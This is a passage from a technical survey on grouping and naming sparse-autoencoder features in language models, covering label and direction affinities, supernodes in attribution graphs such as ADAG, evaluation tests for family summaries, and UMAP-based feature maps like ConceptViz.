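Zhang and Wang compared the similarity of embedded labels with the cosine between decoder directions for 95,206 pairs of features from 136 dictionaries. The rank correlation was 0.42 overall, with a median of 0.43 for individual dictionaries, and it was positive in 130 of the 136. The link is consistent but moderate, since one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Errors in the labels probably weaken the correlation, so the true agreement between meaning and direction may be higher.

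Zhang and Wang conclude that cosine similarity is a defensible stand-in for similarity of meaning. This is reasonable for their purpose of finding near-duplicate features, which have a cosine of at least 0.7, but less convincing for families, where most pairs have lower cosines. The study also compares only pairs of features, so it does not show how closely complete label-based families would match direction-based ones. Clustering the same dictionary both ways and computing the adjusted mutual information between the results would measure this.

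Label groups should differ most from firing-based groups when the window is long. Features that fire together in a bus timetable, for example, would have very different labels. Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of disagreement by keeping pairs of features that often fired in the same documents (a normalized PMI above 0.6, where 1 means always together) but had labels with a similarity below 0.2.

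In a sample of The Pile, the method linked question-and-answer features to software features, because the collection includes many pages from the programming site Stack Exchange. In a set of internet comments, it linked features for offensive language to features for race, gender and religion. Families based only on labels would hide both patterns. For someone auditing a dataset, the feature pairs that score high on one affinity and low on the other may be more useful than either set of families.

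Labels can also be too coarse to distinguish features that differ in a precise way. Cao, Do and Thai studied Gemma 2 2B features that fire on the equals sign in sums such as "5 + 3 =". They ran all 100 sums of two single digits to see exactly what each feature tracked, such as whether the first number was 5. They then used several methods to find the feature most similar to a given one. Ten volunteers compared the matches without knowing which method had produced them, and clearly preferred those from optimal transport to those from decoder directions or from a language model that read the labels.

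## Naming and summarizing a whole family with a language model

A summary of a family can be too broad or too narrow. Take an invented family of five features with these labels:

- late-running trains
- canceled flights
- road closures
- ferries held in port by storms
- passengers seeking refunds after delays

"Transport" fits all five features but is too broad, because it would also fit features for car repairs or bicycle lanes. "Delayed trains and canceled flights" is too narrow because it covers only two of the five, so someone looking for road closures would skip the family. If the nearest neighboring family covers timetables, ticket sales and departure boards, a better summary is "Disrupted journeys, not timetables or ticket sales." It covers all five features and helps the reader choose between the two families. A language model that saw only the five labels could not have written that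 summary, because the labels don't show that the other family exists.

### What the summarizer sees

Member labels make for the shortest prompt, and O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o nothing else to write its descriptions from. But any errors in the labels carry over into the summary. For example, given the 16 SmolLM2 labels about double angle brackets, a summarizer would report a family for double angle brackets. Adding passages on which the members fire could help it detect the mistake, but makes the prompt much longer.

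A summarizer's input can also include the output tokens that the members promote or suppress. This matters when a feature fires on one kind of token and promotes another. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, describe a feature that fires on words such as "in" and "from" and promotes names such as Beijing and Canberra. They label it "say capital city", although it would look like a feature for prepositions if judged only by the words it fires on.

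Contrasting examples show the summarizer what does not belong to the family. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations with Anthropic's Claude and names the groups. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy leaks from that tool, the summarizer receives a random sample from the group it is summarizing and a sample from other groups. For features, the most useful contrasting examples would come from the nearest families, since a random family is usually too different to show where the family's boundary is.

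Another way to get contrast is to name all the families in one prompt. Jiang and colleagues did this for clusters of texts. For each cluster, the prompt listed the five features that most distinguished it from the other texts, plus its five most central texts. The prompt required every name to be different and allowed the answer "UNCLEAR". Requiring different names may lead the model to invent a distinction between two families that are really the same.

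A large dictionary is also too big for one prompt. Ten 30-token items for each of the 814 families in *Anatomy of Post-Training* would take about 244,000 tokens.

### Which members to show

A summarizer may receive only a sample of a large family. Random samples are representative on average but easily miss a minority theme. If 10% of the members share a theme, a random sample of five misses it 59% of the time, and a sample of twenty misses it 12% of the time.

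A summary based on the most central members describes the family's core clearly but leaves out its edges. In the chain from "rivers" to "loans", the two central features are "river banks" and "banks", so the summary might mention neither end. Using only the passages where features fire most strongly creates a similar bias, since those passages show little about what the features do when they fire weakly. It is safer to split the family into subgroups and sample from each. For a family that tracks a quantity, this means sampling along the whole scale.

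### Summaries of summaries

If families sit inside larger families, the summarizer can write the higher levels from the original labels or from the summaries one level down. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, used lower summaries in a study of images. They edited photographs to make vision-language models more likely to choose them, and had a model describe what had changed in each. They then summarized the descriptions in four steps:

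1. Turn each description into a vector and build a tree by agglomerative clustering.
2. Cut the tree at several heights, halving the number of groups each time.
3. Summarize each of the smallest groups from the original descriptions. A group of one keeps its text unchanged.
4. Summarize each larger group from the summaries of the groups inside it.

The same steps would work with feature labels in place of the descriptions. Every prompt stays short, and a reader can trace a high-level theme back to individual items. However, a mistake at one level passes to the levels above. A lower-level group of two features can also influence the result as much as a group of sixty unless the prompt gives the sizes.

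Cherep and colleagues tested their top-level summaries by using them as instructions for an image editor. For hotels, houses and job candidates, the summaries worked better than a generic instruction to make the image more appealing. For products they worked worse, probably because a single summary drawn from 20 product categories was too broad to suit both a backpack and a bed. When each category had its own summary, models chose the edited photographs 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the generic instruction, though that difference could be chance.

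Clio combines k-means with prompting to build a hierarchy that users can browse from "Writing assistance" down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy". Its developers tested the hierarchy on artificial chats generated from known categories, checking whether the small groups ended up under the right headings. Nobody can run the same test on a real feature dictionary, because its true categories are unknown.

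### Word counts as a cheap baseline

Class-based TF-IDF, or c-TF-IDF, names a group without a language model. It comes from *BERTopic* (2022), a method for finding topics in collections of documents. It joins all the text in a group into one long document, then looks for words that are common there and rare elsewhere. The score of word $x$ in group $c$ is

$$W_{x,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{x,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{f_x}\right)$$

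where $\mathrm{tf}_{x,c}$ is the number of times the word appears in the group, $f_x$ is the number of times it appears in all groups together, and $A$ is the average number of words per group. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) divides the first term by the group's total word count, which makes scores comparable between large and small groups. The highest-scoring words serve as the group's name.

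The formula contrasts each family with the others by giving words that appear in every family a score close to zero. This removes stock phrases such as "mentions of" from labels. But short labels contain few words to count. In the family of disrupted journeys, each content word appears once, so the rarest word in the dictionary's labels scores highest. Suppose the average family has 20 words of labels, and that "ferries" appears 3 times in the whole dictionary's labels and "trains" 40 times. With natural logarithms, "ferries" scores 2.04 and "trains" 0.41, although ferries are no more typical of the family. Word counts also cannot show that "late-running", "canceled" and "closures" have anything in common.

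The method should do better on the passages where features fire, because words such as "delayed" will recur there. It can also choose examples for a language model to read. *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains that BERTopic scores individual documents in the same way and picks those whose word scores are most similar to the group's. A language model's summary should at least be better than this method's top five words, which take almost no compute to produce.

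### Supernodes began as a manual step

Supernodes are the families in an attribution graph, which is a circuit diagram for one prompt. A common example is a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Many features respond to Texas in some way, and grouping them into a single "Texas" node between "Dallas" and "Austin" makes the graph easier to follow.

At first, researchers grouped the nodes by hand. They read the passages on which each feature fired most strongly and the output tokens it promoted, then grouped features that seemed to play the same role. Fully annotating one graph could take one to two hours. The right groups also depend on the prompt. For the Dallas question, features for neighboring southern states might share a supernode while Texas has its own, but a single group might be better for a question about the climate of the South.

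### ADAG

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process, from tracing the graph to naming the supernodes. In their experiments, they use individual neurons from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than dictionary features, though the method would work with features too. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens.

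The affinity comes from each neuron's attribution profile, which has two parts. The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from each earlier token. The output contribution estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Both multiply a value by a gradient:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

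Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$, and $y_j$ is the score of possible next token $j$.

Arora and colleagues use these profiles because the usual evidence, passages with highlighted tokens, shows where a neuron fires but not which earlier words made it fire. They sampled 128 neurons from every layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers.

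For two neurons, let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input attributions on a prompt and $c$ the cosine similarity of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

and the final affinity is the average over all prompts where both neurons appear in the graph. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$ it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, $c$ is zero and so is their similarity. This is useful for steering, because a supernode with opposing members would partly cancel itself out.

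Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into supernodes. The researchers compared several versions on questions about state capitals. These are the results for 64 supernodes:

| Method | Silhouette score | Variation in size | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering, harmonic mean | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Spectral clustering, ordinary mean | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| k-means on joined profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

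The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer a neuron is to its own group than to the nearest other group. Spectral clustering clearly beats k-means, while the harmonic mean improves only slightly on the ordinary mean. A score of 0.19 is still low, so many neurons lie near a boundary between supernodes.

To describe a supernode, ADAG averages its members' profiles and writes several candidates for each of two descriptions, one of the input words that activate it and one of the outputs it promotes or suppresses. A second model predicts the profile's numbers from each candidate alone, and ADAG keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the true numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 then names all the supernodes, using one to three words for each, from a single prompt that contains both descriptions of every supernode. The prompt bans vague words such as "focus" and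 "response". Supernodes that suppress something get names such as "not[state capitals]".

On eight supernodes that people grouped by hand, the automatic input descriptions scored 0.77 on average and an expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The language model has an advantage in this comparison because it kept the best of 20 attempts, as judged by the same predictor that did the scoring.

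### Where ADAG's names go wrong

Intervention experiments support some of the names. On the Dallas question, Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" supernode to zero cut this to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Other names hide a disagreement between the two descriptions. The input description for "Florida geography" mentions Tucson, Cedar and Birmingham, none of which suggests Florida. The output description mentions Tallahassee and Jacksonville, which is evidently where the short name came from. Someone who read only the name would not know that the description of what activates the supernode was probably wrong.

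A name can also be too narrow. In a test on addition, the supernode "sums near 42" was active for sums near both 40 and 140. Names are not stable either. The paper calls the same supernode "urgent medication reminders" in one place and "medical pronouns" in another.

The most serious problem is a name that misleads readers about a supernode's effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user has five unidentified pills left and asks which to take. Llama gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Setting the "pills safety redirect" supernode to zero raised this to 88%, as its name would lead one to expect. But doubling the "safety refusal trigger" supernode also raised it, to 66%, although the name suggests it should fall. An auditor should therefore test a supernode's effect before relying on its name.

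### Annotating graphs in three phases

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which a language model reads feature descriptions and sorts them. They used Gemma 2 2B with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict the output of an MLP layer from its input. GPT-5 mini first describes every feature in the graph from five passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases, each time with the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens in view:

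1. **Discover.** The model reads the 50 features with the most influence on the answer. It creates and names supernodes, and leaves irrelevant features ungrouped.
2. **Assign.** It reads the other features in batches of 50 and puts each in an existing supernode or leaves it ungrouped. It may create a new supernode, but the instructions say this should be rare.
3. **Refine.** It merges equivalent supernodes, moves misplaced features, improves unclear names, and dissolves supernodes that are irrelevant or merely describe grammar.

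The features that come first shape the categories, as they do in any running list of groups. Here the most influential features come first, which is sensible for explaining an answer, but a whole dictionary has no such natural order.

Names can have at most five words and must use everyday vocabulary. A feature that represents Texas cannot share a supernode with one that promotes the word "Texas" as the next token, and features that suppress a concept must stay separate from both. The instructions say that leaving a feature ungrouped "is not a failure", but the prompt also tells the model to prefer an existing group in borderline cases. In practice the model often left features ungrouped. It grouped about 208 features per graph, roughly a third of the total in graphs of this kind. A graph of that size cost about 60 cents to annotate.

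The researchers compared these supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model summarized every supernode from its members' descriptions, and a judge took two tests. In feature detection, the judge had to pick the one description out of ten that belonged to a member of the supernode. In text detection, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the supernode's members.

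| Grouping | Features grouped | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The feature detection scores overstate the language model's advantage. The model built its supernodes from the same kind of descriptions that the judge then had to match, so the test favors grouping by label. Text detection uses the original passages, and on that test the language model and the human annotators were about equal. The full pipeline scored 1.4 points higher than the annotators with GPT-5 mini as judge, and about a point lower with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5.

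These results show that the language model's supernodes and the annotators' supernodes are equally easy to describe, not that they group the same features together. Two quite different groupings could score equally well on both tests. An adjusted Rand index between the two groupings would measure how closely they match.

A test on 100 questions about capitals gives better evidence that the supernodes are useful. Half the questions have a state as the unstated middle step, and half have a country. The pipeline found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the graph, and in the third, the graph had no such features. Switching the supernodes off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, so their features did affect the answer. This check matters because GPT-5 mini could see the question and might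 have guessed that a "Texas" group ought to exist.

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Another model rated the annotated graphs for interest, and the researchers read the top ten and considered two interesting. One sentence was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued it with "Fork". Supernodes for rivers were active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and a longer continuation named a fork of the Flathead River, so Gemma may have been planning ahead. On arithmetic, the supernode names were too coarse to show how the model calculates.

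A third approach has a language model write a set of related prompts, then groups features by their responses to those prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the resulting groups, called supernodes, only with random controls, on the grounds that there is no standard grouping method to use as a baseline. It tests one model, and only on questions with one unstated middle step.

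### Can the summary predict where the family fires?

The most direct test of a summary is to give it to a judge along with new passages and ask the judge to predict which passages activate the family. This requires a definition of when a family is active. If one active member is enough, large families will be active often. For example, twenty independent features that each fire on 1% of passages would together cover about 18% of them.

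The test can miss a vague summary, depending on the other passages in it. Suppose the judge takes each summary of the disrupted-journeys family literally, and sees ten passages that activate the family, two for each feature. The other ten passages are either unrelated to travel or come from the timetable family. The F1 scores would be:

| Summary | Against unrelated passages | Against the timetable family |
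|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Delayed trains and canceled flights | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Disrupted journeys, not timetables or ticket sales | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With unrelated passages, the vague summary gets a perfect score and the narrow one gets the worst. A researcher who chose summaries this way would consistently favor broad ones. Patel and colleagues' tests could have the same problem, because their wrong answers came from ungrouped features, many of them irrelevant to the prompt, rather than from neighboring supernodes.

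Their random groups also scored 22% on feature detection, twice what guessing would give. The summarizer's input included descriptions of the features used in the test, so even a loose list of topics could help the judge identify a member. Cao, Do and Thai avoided this overlap by describing a group from three features and testing the description on three others.

### Assigning items from descriptions alone

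Jiang and colleagues tested their text clusters by giving a language model all the cluster descriptions and asking it to assign each text to one cluster. A cluster's score is the share of its own texts that the model assigns to it. For a dictionary, the model would assign features or the passages on which they fire.

They applied this to 1,000 solutions to school math problems, which they had clustered by style of reasoning. The model returned 75% of the texts in a cluster described as using words like "First" and "Then", and 55% in one described as using connectors like "so" and "since". Guessing among the three clusters would return 33%. In a set of film plots with five clusters, one cluster's description, "A group of people uniting for a common purpose", fits many films, and the model returned only 17% of that cluster's texts, less than the 20% expected from guessing.

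This test is better at exposing overlap because the model has to choose between summaries. But a vague summary can still score well while lowering another family's score. If the model assigns every transport passage and some timetable passages to "Transport", that family scores 100% and the timetable family's score falls. Researchers should also report what share of the items assigned to a family belong to it. The model also needs a "none of these" option, or it will put stray features into a family.

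### Telling a real group from a decoy

The decoy test checks whether the passages in a group have something in common. In an informal 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a judge saw two sets of 20 passages, one from a single group and one with a passage from each of 20 other groups, and had to say which set came from a single group. The judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters of activations and about 79% of the time for single SAE features.

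The experiment clustered the model's activation vectors directly rather than grouping features, so it is not evidence that families of features are more coherent than single features. The comparison was also uneven. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate passages, so its top 20 were extremely typical of it. An SAE feature had only about 39 on average, so its top 20 included many on which it fired weakly.

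The judge did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048, although some of the 64 were as broad as "nouns". A group can therefore pass while being too general to help a reader. The test also doesn't use the summaries, so it cannot detect a bad name for a good group. It could if the judge were shown a summary and asked which set it describes. Drawing the decoys from the nearest families would make the test harder for summaries like "Transport", which would fit both sets.

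## Two-dimensional maps for browsing a dictionary

Many researchers draw a two-dimensional map so that readers can browse the named families. Each dot is a feature, nearby dots are supposed to be similar, and family names label the crowded areas. Most of these maps use UMAP, which reduces hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two. A two-dimensional map can't preserve all the distances between features, so readers need to know which ones UMAP tries to preserve.

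### How UMAP places the features

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the method in *UMAP* (2018). The method links each item to its nearest neighbors, then looks for a two-dimensional layout that keeps linked items close together. The items can be decoder directions, embedded labels or anything else with a measure of distance.

1. Find the $k$ nearest neighbors of each feature. For directions and label embeddings, the distance is usually 1 minus the cosine.
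2. Give the link from feature $i$ to its neighbor $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbor, and $\sigma_i$ is whatever number makes the weights of $i$ add up to $\log_2 k$.

3. Combine the two directions of each link into one weight, $W_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij} w_{ji}$. A link in one direction is enough to connect two features.
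4. Choose starting positions from the eigenvectors of the graph, much as in spectral clustering.
5. Pull linked features together and push each feature away from a few others picked at random. Repeat with smaller and smaller moves.

In theory, the last step minimizes

$$-\sum_{i,j} \Big[ W_{ij} \log v_{ij} + (1 - W_{ij}) \log (1 - v_{ij}) \Big], \qquad v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, r_{ij}^{2\beta}}$$

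where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two features on the map. The first term penalizes linked features that are far apart, and the second penalizes unlinked features that are close together.

Step 2 explains much of what a map loses. Take two invented features with $k = 4$, one in a crowded region and one far from everything:

| Neighbor | Cosine with crowded feature | Cosine with isolated feature | Weight in both cases |
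|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The isolated feature's nearest neighbor is five times as far away, but the weights are identical because UMAP measures distance relative to each feature's own surroundings. As a result, a loose family can look as compact as a tight one.

Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what the random sampling in step 5 minimizes, and concluded that UMAP is optimized to reproduce only the graph of nearest neighbors. The exact weights therefore matter less than the theory implies, and less than the choice of affinity and $k$.

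A small $k$ preserves fine detail but tends to break the map into many islands, while a large $k$ gives a better overall layout but blurs small families. With $k = 15$, a common choice, each member of a family of three must have at least a dozen neighbors outside the family, so the three are unlikely to form their own island. The *UMAP* paper also warns that a small $k$ can turn noise into apparent structure, and gives the example of points scattered evenly through a cube that appear to form clusters.

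The other main setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly dots can pack together by changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It doesn't affect the neighbor graph, and the paper calls it essentially aesthetic. Changing this setting alone can make two maps of the same dictionary look very different.

### What a reader can infer from a map

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such maps and compared their uses with the results of earlier experiments. They judged UMAP and t-SNE, an older method, suitable for finding outliers, clusters and a point's neighbors, but unsuitable for comparing distances or cluster densities, or for measuring how well two classes separate. Researchers often use the maps for the unsuitable tasks anyway, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

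The safest inference from a feature map is that two neighboring dots are probably similar by whatever affinity the map uses. Some won't be, because projecting thousands of features onto a plane places some dissimilar ones close together. The reader can check by looking up a feature's nearest neighbors in the original space, which takes a fraction of a second.

Distances between islands are much less reliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret them even when the method does not preserve them. The choice of method can also change what people conclude. In the experiment in *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, viewers interpreted simulated data differently because UMAP and t-SNE drew very different distances between the clusters.

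*Ptolemy* (2026), which maps data analyses instead of features, lets readers infer only that items far apart on the map are unrelated, not how unrelated they are. Even this inference is too strong for a feature that belongs to several families. An "Einstein" feature can be close to both scientist and German features in the dictionary, but it has only one position on the map. If UMAP puts it with the scientists, it may end up far from German features that are just as similar to it.

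The size of an island is also easy to misread. Coenen and Pearce, in *Understanding UMAP*, call relative cluster sizes essentially meaningless because UMAP scales distances locally. An island with more features tends to take up more space, but its size doesn't show how varied those features are or how often they fire. Coenen and Pearce also show that UMAP can fail to separate a tight cluster from a sparse one that surrounds it. For example, a compact family of base64 features could merge into a looser family of code features.

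Empty space on the map has no meaning of its own. Groups on either side of it can be quite similar, and it doesn't indicate that the model lacks a concept. The axes are also arbitrary, so "the left side of the map" is useful only for telling another reader where to look on the same map.

Because of the random steps, repeated runs also give somewhat different maps. The *UMAP* paper tested this on measurements of a million cells and found the method much more stable than t-SNE. A map of only 5% of the cells agreed closely with the full one. Coenen and Pearce recommend drawing several maps with different settings, and an island that appears in only one of them is poor evidence for a family.

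### Anthropic's maps and neighborhoods

Bricken and colleagues published an early feature map in 2023. It combined the 512 features of their smallest dictionary with the 4,096 of the next, both from a one-layer language model. They positioned each feature by its decoder direction, using 15 neighbors, cosine distance and a minimum distance of 0.05. A second map added 16,384 features from a third dictionary and reduced the minimum distance to 0.01.

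Plotting several dictionaries on one map makes feature splitting visible. The researchers saw clusters for base64 and Arabic script, and many tight clusters for other specific contexts. They took this as confirmation that the groups they had noticed while reading features also existed in the decoder directions.

To find the families, they reduced the directions to ten dimensions with a separate UMAP instead of using the two-dimensional map, then ran HDBSCAN with a minimum family size of three. Ten dimensions leave more room than two for a feature to stay close to all its neighbors. *Frequently Asked Questions*, in the documentation for the standard UMAP software, umap-learn, approves of clustering UMAP's output "with care" and recommends HDBSCAN over k-means because the clusters are not always round. The risk is that the clustering algorithm will group any structure that UMAP created from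 noise into a family.

For Claude 3 Sonnet's far larger dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues examined local neighborhoods by choosing a feature and finding the features closest to it in all three dictionaries, measured by the cosine similarity of decoder directions. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still.

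The neighborhood of an immunology feature had several distinct clusters. One covered weakened immune systems and led into specific diseases, then immune responses, then the organs involved. Antibodies and techniques such as vaccination were in another direction. The neighborhood also included features for immunity in the legal and social sense, but these formed a separate cluster well away from the medical ones.

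A feature for inner conflict had no clean clusters around it. Features for balancing tradeoffs lay near features for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were in a different area. Any family boundaries here would have been arbitrary, so a map without boundaries probably describes the region better than a list of families.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the distance between decoder directions corresponds roughly to how related two concepts are. They chose which three neighborhoods to discuss, so we can't tell from them how often this holds. A map of one neighborhood avoids some of the problems of a full map because it has fewer dots and focuses on the close relationships that UMAP handles best. But the reader needs a feature to start from.

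### Maps of Gemma Scope and Llama 3.3 70B

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), from Google's PAIR team, uses UMAP to plot a whole dictionary of 16,384 Gemma Scope features as dots on one map for general readers. The team colored the dots by hierarchical clustering and had a language model name the clusters. Readers can hover over a dot to see its label or search for a feature by name.

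The most noticeable pattern is the large number of programming features, which Hussein and colleagues attribute to the training data. That seems likely, but the number of features on a topic also depends on feature splitting. Hussein and colleagues do not specify whether they placed the features by label or by decoder direction, so a reader cannot tell whether neighboring dots have similar descriptions or similar effects.

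Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* covers a middle layer of a much larger model. Goodfire trained the dictionary on chat data and drew the features with UMAP and DataMapPlot, a tool for interactive maps. The map has clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming and cognitive biases, and a large, detailed cluster for sounds and letters. Placeholders for names, citations and name prefixes also cluster together.

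Features for special formatting tokens and for text repeated in many chats, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, appear as isolated dots or small islands. Goodfire offers two explanations. Special tokens often have very large activations, so their features may also be large and far from the others. Alternatively, the model and dictionary may have memorized text that recurs so often. The first explanation works only if the map's distance depends on vector length, which cosine distance ignores.

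Goodfire also removed about 3.5% of the features before publication, including dead features and those it considered harmful. In its dictionary for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it removed about 30%. Many of the harmful features involved graphic descriptions of crime. Removing harmful features is a reasonable precaution for a public steering tool, but it leaves the map without some of the features most relevant to someone looking for dangerous behavior. As of February 2026, Goodfire has retired the demo and the programming interface.

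### Starting from chosen concepts

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, argue against drawing the whole dictionary, partly because of overplotting, where dots cover one another. On a map of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 16,384 dots five pixels wide would cover about a third of the area even if none overlapped, and 65,536 could not fit without overlapping. The largest Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live features, which would put about 12 on each pixel.

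Their other main objection is that UMAP distorts neighborhoods, separating similar features and placing unrelated ones together. Zooming in fixes overplotting but not this distortion. In one of their examples, two features for music albums are each other's nearest neighbors in the original space, but the UMAP view misrepresents how close they are.

Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. Another has 1,683 academic topics in eight disciplines. For each concept, the tool retrieves features whose labels have an embedding similarity to the concept above 0.5. The researchers applied it to dictionaries of about 65,000 features for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers.

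The tool then draws the selected features in two ways, with UMAP and with a method called ball mapper:

1. Choose a radius. By default, the tool picks it from the distribution of cosine distances between features.
2. Pick a feature as a center and draw a ball around it that contains every feature within the radius. Keep adding centers until every feature is in at least one ball.
3. Draw each ball as a node, and link two nodes if their balls share a feature.
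4. If a ball has too many features (more than five by default), shrink the radius by a tenth and try again.

The four invented features in the chaining example are "rivers", "river banks", "banks" and "loans". With a radius of 0.25 and "rivers" as the first center, the first ball contains "rivers" and "river banks". A second ball around "banks" contains "river banks", "banks" and "loans". The graph has two nodes, linked because both contain "river banks". Unlike a thresholded graph or average linkage, ball mapper both keeps the two groups and shows what connects them. But the result depends on the order of the centers, since starting from "river banks" would make "banks" the shared feature.

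In Gemma, one ball mapper node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, at the border between food and animals. A chain of overlapping nodes connected computer science to mathematics. For the everyday concepts, UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers, while ball mapper showed several smaller ones. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about UMAP's clusters, but it does not prove that the smaller clusters are correct, because they depend on the radius used in ball mapper.

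A more basic limitation is that a feature appears only if its label matches something on the list. The tool therefore inherits every labeling error and can't reveal concepts that nobody would think to list, such as "base64 strings that decode to readable text". The paper presents example findings but no user study, so it doesn't show whether the gain in accuracy leads to better results for users.

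### ConceptViz

In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) combined a full map with a concept search and tested the system with users. It covers the 26 Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features. GPT-4o mini had already labeled the features for Neuronpedia. The system uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to turn each label into a vector of 3,072 numbers and draws the map from these vectors.

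UMAP places the dots using 15 neighbors, cosine distance and a minimum distance of 0.3. The minimum distance is six times that of Anthropic's first map, so the dots are more spread out and easier to select. The researchers formed the families using agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. This avoids chaining and tends to produce groups of similar size.

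They cut the tree at 10, 30 and 90 clusters, which average about 1,640, 550 and 180 features each. They name each cluster with the five words from its labels that have the highest c-TF-IDF scores. As the user zooms in, the map moves from coarse clusters to finer ones. Hexagonal tiles replace crowded dots, and smaller clusters have colors close to those of the clusters that contain them.

The user starts by typing a concept. GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording, and the system ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best-matching features each one has. After the user picks a layer, the map marks the query with a red pin and highlights the matching features. For any feature, the user can then compare how strongly passages activate it with how well they fit its label, test it on new text, and steer the model with it.

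In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant" and followed the map from science to food to an environmental cluster, which contained a feature labeled as references to plants. One passage activated the feature strongly but did not fit the label, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature evidently responds to the word as well as to the botanical meaning.

In another demonstration, the user found a superhero feature in a cluster called "individuals". A neighboring feature on the map responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules. Nearness on a map should help users make this kind of discovery. The cluster name was less helpful, since few people looking for superheroes would think to open "individuals".

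The user study had 12 participants, all undergraduate or master's students in computer science with some experience of language model research. Three had worked on explaining AI systems, and all knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent another 20 minutes exploring a topic of their choice, aiming to find and check at least one feature. Afterward, they completed a questionnaire and an interview.

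Participants rated the map an average of 4.50 out of 5 for helping them understand how features are distributed. The other five parts of the system scored between 4.42 and 4.58. Ease of learning had the lowest average, 4.33, while the overall workflow and willingness to use the system again both averaged 4.67. Several participants said they found things they were not looking for. One complained that the map sometimes failed to separate features relevant to the query from irrelevant ones.

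These ratings show that people with some background liked the system, but not that it helped them find better features or find them faster. The researchers reported no accuracy or completion times, and participants had no other tool to compare it with. Both tasks began with a concept, so a search box with a ranked list of matching labels might have worked as well. To measure what the map adds, the researchers would need a second group using the same system without it. They acknowledge that their participants were not novices and that guided tasks may not reflect real research.

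### Maps, search boxes and ranked lists

Search should work better than a map when the user can name the target. Someone who wants a feature for negative emotions can type those words and read ten labels, without learning a map's layout. Search by embedding also finds labels with different wording, which a keyword search would miss. Neither kind of search can find a feature whose label is wrong or help a user who does not know what to ask for.

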